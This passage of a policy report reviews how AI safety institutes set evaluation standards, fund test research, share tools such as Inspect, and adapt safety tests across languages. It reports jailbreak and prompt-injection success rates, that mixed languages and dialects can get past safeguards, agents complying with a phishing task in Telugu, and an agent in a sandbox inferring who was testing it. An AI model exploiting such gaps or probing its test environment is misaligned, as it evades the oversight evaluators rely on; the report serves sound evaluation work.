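The ratings are Fort's own judgements, and she doesn't explain how she reached them. Her text is sometimes milder than the table. She writes that limiting membership to the Seoul signatories "might slightly decrease" legitimacy, but rates it "low" in the table. She says that countries could use all three models at once.

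**The Seoul signatories.** In the 2024 Seoul Declaration, 11 jurisdictions committed to cooperate on AI safety. Fort wanted their institutes to set common standards through what is now the Network. All of the signatories except Germany and Italy belong to it, as does Kenya, which was not an original signatory. The Network published detailed guidance on automated tests about 20 months after its founding, which is quick compared with a five-year revision cycle and supports Fort's "high" rating for responsiveness. The institutes also test models together. The news on NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page includes a joint UK-US assessment of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

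But the Network has produced guidance, not standards, and has set no safety thresholds. Fort expected the signatories to agree easily because their values were similar. That assumption is weaker now because CAISI's instructions include resisting foreign regulation of American technology, and the EU is the member with binding rules. Fort also suggested that the Network send its texts to SC 42, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

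**The US and China.** Fort hoped that political support for this model might form before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. CAISI and a Chinese counterpart do not appear to have published any joint standard. Fort had proposed incident response as a subject for cooperation, but the US went ahead alone, and CAISI wrote its incident-response practices with American security agencies. CAISI also evaluates Chinese models and looks for malign influence in adversaries' systems, which makes it an awkward partner for building trust. SC 42 may be a more practical place for the two countries to agree, because both are active in ISO and IEC.

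Under the globally inclusive model, institutes would advise their national standards bodies and perhaps supply experts to SC 42's working groups. The zero drafts come close to this model, although NIST's standards staff, not CAISI, run the project. Fort's "low" rating for responsiveness looks right so far, but the testing draft has been delayed at NIST, not at ISO. A government agency that consults widely before submitting a text can lose much of the time it hoped to save.

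None of the three routes has yet produced a formal standard for testing frontier models. The Seoul group has come closest to useful common practice, but SC 42 is still the only route that can lead to an ISO standard.

### Regulation: the EU code of practice

The EU wrote its own evaluation requirements without waiting for ISO. The AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations for the most capable general-purpose models but gives little detail on them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

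Internal validity means a score reflects the model's performance on the test and not a mistake in the method, such as a check that fails to recognize some correct answers. The Network also advises aiming for external validity, meaning that results hold outside the test, and reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat them.

A developer that signs the code commits to these requirements. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard for developers' duties under the Act, the developer can point to its compliance with the code to show the AI Office that it has met them. The Act attaches a presumption of compliance to harmonised standards, so the code gives developers somewhat weaker protection, although Araujo and colleagues wrote that following the code creates the same presumption. CEN and CENELEC have worked mainly on standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and not on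 general-purpose models, so the code will probably remain the main reference for frontier evaluations for some time.

This route can also give legal weight to the institutes' own guidance. To decide whether an evaluation was state of the art, the AI Office could compare it with the method that the Network published in July, which the EU helped to write. A developer that had tuned its prompts on the questions it used for the final score would then struggle to defend the result. However, the AI Office doesn't have to use the guidance this way.

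### Government purchasing

Governments can also impose guidance as customers. The legal commentary *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (Mondaq, 2026) points out that NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, became compulsory for federal contractors through the government's purchasing rules and FedRAMP, its approval scheme for cloud services. A company with no federal business can ignore those purchasing rules, but few large software companies have no federal business.

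CAISI took a first step along this route in March 2026, when it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other US agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try different models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, CAISI will help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test models in real federal work. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

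This advice would bind a supplier only if an agency adopted a checklist and made the supplier's contract depend on it. GSA has drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate AI systems it buys. The clause also covers government data, security incidents and ideological content. But the announcement of the agreement didn't mention the clause. A GSA spokesman didn't answer FedScoop's questions about the agency's current evaluation practices, what its scoring criteria would be, or whether it would publish the assessments.

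The comparison with SP 800-53 also has limits. An auditor can check whether a supplier has a particular security control in place, but deciding whether a benchmark suits an agency's work takes judgement. An agency with few technical staff may instead ask for a high score on a well-known test. CAISI's help with interpretation may therefore be more useful than the checklists.

### Accrediting evaluators

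An accreditation body inspects product-testing laboratories, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for such laboratories. NIST already accredits laboratories in other fields. For example, US agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use cryptographic modules that have passed tests at an accredited laboratory.

For AI, a standards body would first have to publish a test method. An accreditation body would then check that an evaluator had competent staff, secure systems, good records and enough independence, and could carry out the method reliably. A regulator or government buyer would then accept reports only from accredited evaluators, which would make the method binding in practice even if no law named it.

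No institute appears to accredit AI evaluators yet. The closest proposal is the draft Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license private auditors. The EU code creates some demand for qualified independent evaluators by asking signatories to use them in many cases, but it excuses signatories that search for one and can't find one. An official list of accredited evaluators would make that excuse harder to use.

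The obstacle is that NIST's framework doesn't prescribe a test method. If it becomes a standard in its present form, an accreditation body could check an evaluator's record-keeping and its reasons for choosing a test, but not whether it had run a prescribed test correctly. People might then trust an accredited evaluator's scores more than the inspection justified.

### Whether to standardise now or wait

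Fort argues for acting early, saying that standards can turn regulation into workable instructions, give companies clear guidelines and provide a common baseline for comparing evaluations. NIST's consultations produced a similar argument, that delay could lead to incompatible rules worldwide. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, Richards (2025) supported the zero-draft process in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* and called for voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise".

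NIST itself considers it too early to standardize test methods, with good reason. If SC 42 fixed a method in 2027 and kept to its usual review cycle, the method might not change until 2032. Evaluators still disagree about how to test agents and whether a model can tell that it is being tested, so a detailed standard could force them to keep using a method they knew was poor.

A standard without methods can give developers clear duties, such as stating a test's purpose and keeping full records, but it can't provide the comparability between developers' scores that Fort wants. Two evaluators could both follow NIST's framework, or Appendix 3 of the EU code, and still rank models C and D in opposite orders because one used a shared prompt and the other tuned its prompts.

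On this evidence, the best approach is to standardise definitions, documentation and reporting now, and to keep test methods in guidance that the institutes can revise every year. Documentation requirements do little harm if the science changes, and they make mistakes easier to find. NIST's choices in the pilot fit this approach, though NIST may not have intended that.

Delaying a standard doesn't prevent large companies from shaping it. Fort, who favours early standards, warns that most of SC 42's members lack deep expertise in AI and rely on domestic organisations for it, which gives these companies an opening to influence the text. She proposes that institutes become the main advisers to their national standards bodies. That would bring in expertise from outside the industry, but UK AISI and CAISI depend on the same companies for voluntary access to unreleased models, and an institute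 that pushed for a costly testing rule could lose that access.

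## Paying for research and shared test software

To revise their guidance every year, institutes need new tests to recommend, and someone has to pay for them. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Tasks that separate the leading models this year may be too easy to separate them next year.

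Developers have little reason to pay for replacement benchmarks. A good benchmark costs money to build and helps every competitor, and a company gains little from a test its own model might fail in public. Small evaluators have more to gain, but few can afford to build tests or the software that runs them. Some institutes therefore give grants to outside researchers or release their own software for free.

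### UK grants

UK AISI's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 for research on protecting systems such as financial markets and healthcare. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 projects won seed grants of up to £200,000 each. Granted AI, a grants directory, puts the whole fund at £8.5 million and the first phase at £4 million. The first-phase figure equals 20 grants of the maximum size.

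The UK government's £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. Academics and non-profit organisations in any country could apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000. They had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, according to UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports more than a hundred applications in three months. The institute had planned to pay at the end of each project but switched to monthly payments in arrears because the wait was hard on smaller organisations. It does not appear to have published the number of awards, but the budget would cover between 25 and 100.

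The Alignment Project is much larger. It began in July 2025 with £15 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on similar projects the year before, and with the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, another UK agency.

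By February 2026 new partners had raised the total to £27 million. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

Much of this money will not produce tests. Of the three projects UK AISI chose to describe, one is an AI system designed to be safe, one applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI, and one aims to make training more predictable. UK AISI also recommends projects of 6 to 24 months, which is short for a benchmark because it needs new questions and corrections for as long as people use it.

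In February, UK AISI said that applications for another round of grants would open in the summer. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

### Canadian grants

Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that the Canadian government awarded C$27 million to CIFAR, an outside research charity, to run an independent programme for the country's AI safety institute. That is more than half of the institute's C$50 million.

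CIFAR has announced four sets of grants. The figures below for the first three come from *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* (Academica) and *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Those for the latest round come from CIFAR's call for proposals and *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026).

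| Announced | Grants | Amount of each | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | Misinformation, language models and AI in real-world use |
| November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | Dialect bias; synthetic evidence in courts |
| February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year | Canadian projects in the Alignment Project |
| March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for two years | Social sciences and humanities |

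The 24 grants total just over C$4 million, so as of March 2026 CIFAR had not announced how it would spend most of the money. The earliest results include a study in which the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models.

Several grants pay for work on evaluation methods. One team is developing benchmarks for robots, coding systems and self-driving cars. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model refuses all 10,000 requests for dangerous information in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would answer about 300 of every million such requests. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools for rare events, which evaluators of language models seldom use.

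### Free software for running tests

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024. An evaluator using Inspect writes a test in three parts: a dataset of questions, a solver that produces the answers, and a scorer that grades them. For the software-repair benchmark, the dataset would be the 200 faulty programs. The solver would be the prompt and any tools the model may use, and the scorer would insert each repair and run the program. To test another model, the evaluator can change only the model's name.

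Inspect also provides ready-made agents. It logs each prompt, answer, tool call and score in a standard format, so a second evaluator can check the first one's work. In November 2024 UK AISI added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests that run in the software. Later releases include a toolkit for sandboxes (the isolated environments in which evaluators run agents) and two programs for reading long logs, Inspect Scout and Transect. In June 2026 the institute released its Engineering Playbook, along with parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

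Singapore's Project Moonshot comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up, rather than from the Digital Trust Centre. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming. Its web interface suits a company that wants to test a chatbot but has few programmers, whereas Inspect is designed for users who can write Python.

Evaluators using either tool must still choose what to test and which settings to use. Two evaluators could run the 200 programs in Inspect with the same agent and get different scores because one stops each attempt after 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and the other after 500,000. The logs would show why the scores differed, but not which limit to use. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress.

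The software's defaults carry a similar risk, because an evaluator with no time for elicitation will probably use the agent that comes with it, which may suit one developer's models better than another's. A fault in a shared scorer would also shift everyone's results in the same direction, so agreement between two institutes that use Inspect is weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement between two that wrote their own software.

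Users also have to secure their own test environments. When UK AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent worked out which organisation was testing it and inferred the identity of a staff member, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. A small evaluator with less expertise shouldn't assume that installing the software will contain its agents.

### Who chooses the projects

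A funder with a list of priorities can steer researchers towards the threats it already worries about. UK AISI requires proposals to the Alignment Project to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. It will consider subjects outside its list only if they bear on AI safety, and its remit excludes bias. CIFAR pays for work on dialect bias and on Indigenous communities' control of their data. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), the call for the March 2026 round, bases 35% of the mark on potential benefit to society and 25% on originality. Several funders with different priorities probably protect the field better than one funder that tries to be neutral.

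UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) has the fullest rules on conflicts of interest. Each shortlisted applicant works with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helps improve the proposal. Sponsors can't sit on the panel that assesses the final version or tell applicants the result. Applicants must declare money from other sources. Reviewers consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but the rules don't define a conflict or explain what a reviewer who has one must do.

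The independent panel also joins only after sponsors have reviewed the quality of first-stage applications. That stage eliminated about 700 of the 800. The panel and a selection board then considered the remaining 101, and more than half of those won grants. UK AISI's own researchers therefore had a large say in which proposals advanced.

CIFAR's Research Council and outside experts judge its proposals, but the 2025 call contains no rule on conflicts of interest. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, as a council member. Four months later she received one of the first ten grants. CIFAR's announcement of the grants doesn't describe how it chose them, and she may well have recused herself. In a small field, the best advisers will often be strong applicants too, so CIFAR would do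 well to publish a recusal rule.

### Company money and the authors of tests

Companies that UK AISI tests also help to pay for its grants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. This money pays for research that might otherwise go unfunded, and OpenAI says it wants to support independent work outside the leading laboratories. *OpenAI and Microsoft back UK Alignment Project*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that OpenAI has said its contribution will not influence which projects are chosen.

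The published rules give researchers less assurance. They date from August 2025, before OpenAI joined, and allow "certain funders" to apply their own scoring to applications. Restrictions on publication depend on the project and who funds it. Before starting work, a researcher whose test might embarrass a co-funder would need a clear right to publish.

Grantees own what they create, including any tests, but the Alignment Project receives a worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The rules don't specify whether a developer in the coalition could obtain a test this way. If one did, its staff could see the questions before UK AISI used them on its model.

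Some grantees build AI systems themselves. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an Alignment Project grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. If such a grantee wrote a benchmark and an institute later graded its system on it, the grantee would have an advantage even without cheating, because it would have spent months studying those tasks. Neither the UK rules nor CIFAR's call covers this case. An institute could reduce the advantage by having another team write the final questions, and could name the benchmark's authors next to the scores.

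### The agreement with Scale AI

In early 2025 CAISI, under its original name, agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Scale said the tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with CAISI and other institutes. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities, which is a reasonable point given CAISI's budget.

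But because sharing is voluntary, an institute can overestimate how well models perform, for example if ten developers take a test and only the four with the best scores share them. Scale also has a commercial interest in keeping developers as customers, and its account of the agreement includes no rule on conflicts of interest. Its conflict of interest grew in June 2025, when Meta, whose rivals Scale was supposed to test, bought 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

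It is unclear whether the agreement is still in force. Scale's account is undated and uses the institute's old name, so it isn't evidence that CAISI kept the arrangement after June 2025. A buyer who sees a score from Scale today shouldn't assume that CAISI helped design the test.

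## Adapting tests to other languages and local conditions

Inspect and Moonshot can run a test in any language, but someone has to supply the questions in that language. The Network's members took nearly all the questions for their joint tests from English benchmarks and translated them. The joint tests showed that translating a test may change what it measures. That finding is still relevant, though the scores are now out of date.

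### How translation changes a test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of safeguards in ten languages. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. A model that refused in English but helped in Malay did not necessarily have weaker safeguards in Malay, because the Malay request was milder. In another prompt, a translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo". The model then declined to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" isn't an English word, so the refusal had nothing to do with safety.

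Laws also differ between countries. A request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is meant to test whether a model protects copyright, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. When the Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by Canadian law, it found that this prompt and some others did not describe anything illegal.

In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt "no", which can sound impolite. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation or only offered a legal alternative. The language model that graded the answers missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning.

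People also mix languages and write informally. Telugu speakers often use English or Hindi words in Telugu sentences, and Farsi speakers may chat in an informal style that differs greatly from the formal Farsi of the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that attackers can use mixed languages, dialects or unusual scripts to get past safeguards. A test written in standard, formal language would miss that weakness.

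Finally, a model may answer in a different language from the prompt. One of the two models in the exercise answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, and one model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects English and Mandarin answers.

### The ten-language exercise

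The Network has published three joint tests, the first in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, the ten-language exercise, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's February 2025 summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The full report followed in June 2025, and Vij and colleagues released it again as a paper in January 2026.

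The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two models that anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the MLCommons consortium, and 48 from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset. The other 251 were prompt injections, which are meant to make a model ignore its original instructions and, for example, reveal a password. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations. Singapore ran the models in every language. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language graded them again.

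Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. The models usually scored slightly lower in other languages than in English, with gaps of no more than about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, however, the English score was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

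The models' weakest results were on jailbreaking. In Japan's analysis, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% and 23% of the time. In 127 cases where the models' Korean and English answers differed, South Korea's institute found that the attack had worked only in Korean in 98 and only in English in 29.

These comparisons are uncertain because the results come from a single run per language and most languages had few reviewers. Canada also translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, so a difference between those languages and Japanese could come from the missing prompts.

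### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in 2025, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Each agent could use simulated tools, such as a program that appeared to send money. Two other models graded the agent's whole sequence of actions.

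| | Ten-language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One large closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed |
| Prompts or tasks per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average acceptable or pass rate, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between automatic grader and people | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–36% for one grader, 23–41% for the other |

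The lower pass rates in the agent exercise don't prove that agents are half as safe as chatbots, because a "pass" meant something different. An agent passed by refusing a harmful request, but on an innocent request it failed if it refused or couldn't operate its tools. In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 39% of the fraud tasks with a malicious user, but all 13 tasks in which an innocent user's request led the agent to a hidden malicious instruction. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret.

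An agent can also appear safe in a language because it works poorly in that language. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but they also failed to operate their tools far more often in Farsi. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were less able to carry out the malicious instructions, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. An institute that ignored this could report good safeguards in languages where a more capable model would be dangerous.

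English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of the larger model. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so most of the small differences between languages mean little. Some individual cases are more informative. Both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company's employee and send customers a fake link for resetting a PIN, but complied in Telugu. *MAPS* (2025), an academic project that extended four agent benchmarks to eleven languages, also found gaps in performance and safety when agents worked in several languages.

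UK AISI led a separate part of the exercise on cybersecurity, which examined test settings rather than languages. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The choice of benchmark affected success more than any setting did. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes, although according to the report this may not hold for more capable models. The temperature setting affected one of the two models, but the report's analysis and summary are inconsistent about which one.

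The logs also contained signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Translating a test creates more opportunities for mistakes like this, because a name may change in the task but not in the tool that looks it up.

### A procedure for adapting a test

The exercises suggest that an institute should start with a local harm or task before looking for a benchmark to translate. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including the fake-link task, which targeted users of M-Pesa, a mobile-money service. A benchmark from a country where people pay by card would probably not include that fraud.

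The institute then decides whether to translate existing questions or write new ones. Translation is cheaper and works when the harm takes much the same form everywhere. Small substitutions can make a translated question more realistic. For the Hindi version of the Kenyan tasks, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money and changed some references to IBANs, the account numbers used in Europe, to UPI, an Indian payment system. If the law is different or a service in the original question has no local equivalent, the institute needs to write a new question.

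Translators need detailed rules. In the ten-language exercise, they had to leave computer code, ciphers, numerals and people's names unchanged. The rule about names seems to have caused problems, since Vij and colleagues list English names in translated prompts among the test's limitations. They now recommend adapting names and places to the culture. For tests of agents, the institutes agreed to follow local programming habits. The Farsi and Telugu teams left tool names in English, as local programmers usually do, and translated the text that passed through the tools.

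Native speakers should then check each question's grammar, meaning and legal status. They should compare it with the original, not with another translation. Some of the Telugu prompts came from English translations of Japanese ones, so a mistake in the English would have carried over into the Telugu. Canada used machine translation for a first draft in both exercises. For the agent tasks, it also had a second native speaker review the first speaker's corrections.

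The institute should ask each model every question several times and record the language of each answer. Singapore's team suggested ending Malay prompts with a request to answer in Malay. That would give cleaner data, but ordinary users seldom add such a request, so a test of everyday use should probably leave it out.

People and an automatic grader then mark the answers separately. They need a third category besides "acceptable" and "unacceptable", since some answers are harmless only because they make no sense. Some Telugu answers were so hard to read that a reviewer could have marked them safe. During the ten-language exercise, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category.

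Reviewers shouldn't see the machine's verdict before they grade. In the ten-language exercise they could see both the verdict and the name of the model, and this may have pulled their grades towards the machine's. In the agent exercise, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main grading sheet. Disagreement was higher, perhaps partly because of this change, but the tasks were also harder to judge.

The last steps are to measure how well the grader agrees with people and to publish a separate result for each language, since an average over ten languages would hide the differences between them. Each result should include the number of questions, the share of answers in the wrong language and the share that nobody could classify.

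### When 95% agreement isn't enough

An automatic grader can agree with people almost all the time and still miss most of the harmful answers, as the Japanese institute's results for the AILuminate prompts show. People and the grader each judged 400 answers from each model. The first five rows below are the institute's counts, and the percentages and the last row are calculated from them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
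|---|---|---|
| Answers | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Harmful answers the grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Harmful answers the grader missed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers the grader called harmful | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Share of harmful answers caught | 51% | 37% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The grader agreed with people more often on Model 2 but caught a smaller share of that model's harmful answers, missing 19 of 30. Agreement was high because 370 of the 400 answers were acceptable and the grader got all of those right. A grader that called every answer acceptable would have agreed with people 92.5% of the time.

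Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this problem. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that chance would produce, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For Model 2, the grader and the people agreed on 381 of 400 answers, so *p*ₒ is 0.9525. The grader called 97.25% of the answers acceptable and the people 92.5%. If they had decided independently, they would both have said "acceptable" 89.96% of the time and both "harmful" 0.21% of the time, so *p*ₑ is about 0.902. Kappa is about 0.52, lower than for Model 1. The share of harmful answers that the grader caught is easier to understand than kappa, and an institute should publish it as well.

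The missed answers also distort the comparison between models. Model 2's rate of acceptable answers was about 13 points higher than Model 1's when people judged the answers, but only 7.5 points higher when the grader did.

The pattern of errors can help an institute decide which answers people should check. This grader never called an acceptable answer harmful, so reviewing the answers it flagged would have found no errors. About 5% of the Model 2 answers that it accepted were harmful, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about five harmful answers, enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure it precisely. Vij and colleagues found that disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, so an institute could have people check every accepted answer that starts with a warning.

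Human grades aren't a perfect reference. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes a reviewer changed their own grade when they saw the same answer again. An institute should therefore measure how well reviewers agree with one another before it attributes a disagreement to an error by the automated grader. In the ten-language exercise, the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers but on no more than 5% of those in Kiswahili, a language with far less training data. Differences between the reviewers may explain part of that gap.

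Reports should also define what counts as a disagreement. Seah and colleagues report that the weaker grader's disagreement rate in the agent exercise was at most 41% in any language, but the chapter on Hindi gives 44% for fraud and 52% for leaks. The 41% figure counts only disagreements about whether the agent passed. Some language chapters also count disagreements about how it failed, which may explain the difference.

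### Guidance and tests for local users

Companies that test their own chatbots have less time for all this than an institute does. Singapore's IMDA, the regulator that set up the AI Verify Foundation, has written guidance for them, the Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability. Frontier Enterprise's *Singapore opens for scrutiny its ‘starter kit’ for generative AI apps* reports that IMDA asked the industry in May 2025 for comments on a draft covering four risks. Version 1.0 followed in January 2026. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, data leaks, prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and biased decisions, which the draft did not cover.

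The kit is voluntary. IMDA (2026) drew on tests of real applications by more than 30 companies and on comments from more than 60, so the kit probably reflects the problems of businesses better than those of their customers. A company can run the kit's tests in Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* demonstrates a test for data leaks in which OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the answers and the software turns the score into a rating from A to E. A company with customers who write in Malay or Tamil should have people check a sample of GPT-4o's grades before it relies on a high rating.

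Singapore has also collected new local questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report* reports that in late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, asked more than 350 people from nine countries to look for stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages. The participants wrote their own prompts, which avoids the problems of translation but makes the results harder to compare, because each person tested the models differently.

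France's compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture runs rather than the country's AI safety institute, also relies on users' questions. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one, and the service ranks the models by these votes. The ranking reflects what French users ask and like. It is weak evidence about safety, because a user may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a cautious correct one, or a harmful answer to a refusal.

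Writing local tests doesn't give a country control over how others use them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of all ten Network members in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from grading answers to designing tasks, but the published reports don't record it running a model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models never became more than partly independent.

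Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to run the tests. But an institute that depends on a partner may be unable to repeat its test on next year's models. Help with computing costs would be more useful to such an institute if it came with the right to choose what to test and to publish the results.

### Local fit or comparable scores

Members of the Network disagree on how local a test should be. In the report on the ten-language exercise, the Canadian team urges the institutes to consider regional law and culture when they choose prompts. The South Korean team wants prompts general enough that results don't depend too heavily on one country's culture. Both positions are reasonable, but if Kenya and South Korea each write their own questions and a model scores 80% in Kenya and 70% in South Korea, nobody can tell whether its safeguards are weaker in Korean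 or the Korean questions were harder. Literal translations of the same question may also differ in difficulty, as the Malay "forge" prompt shows.

An institute can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing models within each language instead of comparing scores across languages. Every model that takes the Kiswahili test answers the same questions, so translation mistakes affect all of them, though not always equally. The agent exercise supports this approach. Its pass rates varied across languages with no consistent pattern, but the larger model beat the smaller one in all nine languages.

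Governments that want to compare languages could use a shared set of questions and a local set, and report the scores separately. The shared set would contain only requests that mean the same thing and are equally harmful everywhere, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. The local set would cover topics like mobile-money fraud or national copyright law, and its scores would be used only within that country. Any test in several languages has to choose between shared and local questions, including UK AISI's RealityTest, which covers five languages.

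The shared set of tests would have to be small, because many harms depend on local law or services. It would also give countries the least information about the harms specific to them. A government that relied only on the international comparison could conclude that a model was safe for its citizens when nobody had tested it on the frauds they face.

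## Setting up a public leaderboard

An institute that gives every model the same Kiswahili test can publish the scores as a ranking. It could instead write a report on each model, describe the overall trend without naming any model, or send each developer its own results in confidence.

| Form of publication | Buyers | The public | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing leaderboard | Can compare current models on one test | Can see who leads and how fast scores are rising | Learn where they stand, but may tune their models to the test |
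| Report on a named model | Get detail on that model, but may find nothing similar on its rivals | Can see particular weaknesses | Face criticism that rivals may escape |
| Anonymised trend report | Get little help in choosing a model | Can see how abilities and risks are changing | Risk little embarrassment, so have less reason to refuse access |
| Confidential feedback | Get no information | Benefit only if the developer acts on it | Can fix problems before release |

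### Whether to rank at all

UK AISI uses every form in the table except the leaderboard. Its Frontier AI Trends Report describes the progress of frontier models without identifying them. Confidential feedback can do more good than publication before a model is released. For example, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that UK AISI had found in GPT-5.

A report on a named model gives more detail than a leaderboard, but the institute has to choose which model to report on, and politicians can exploit that choice. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* describes how the commerce secretary thanked President Trump for his AI policy while publicising a NIST report on a Chinese developer. A leaderboard with open entry gives the government less control over which models are evaluated.

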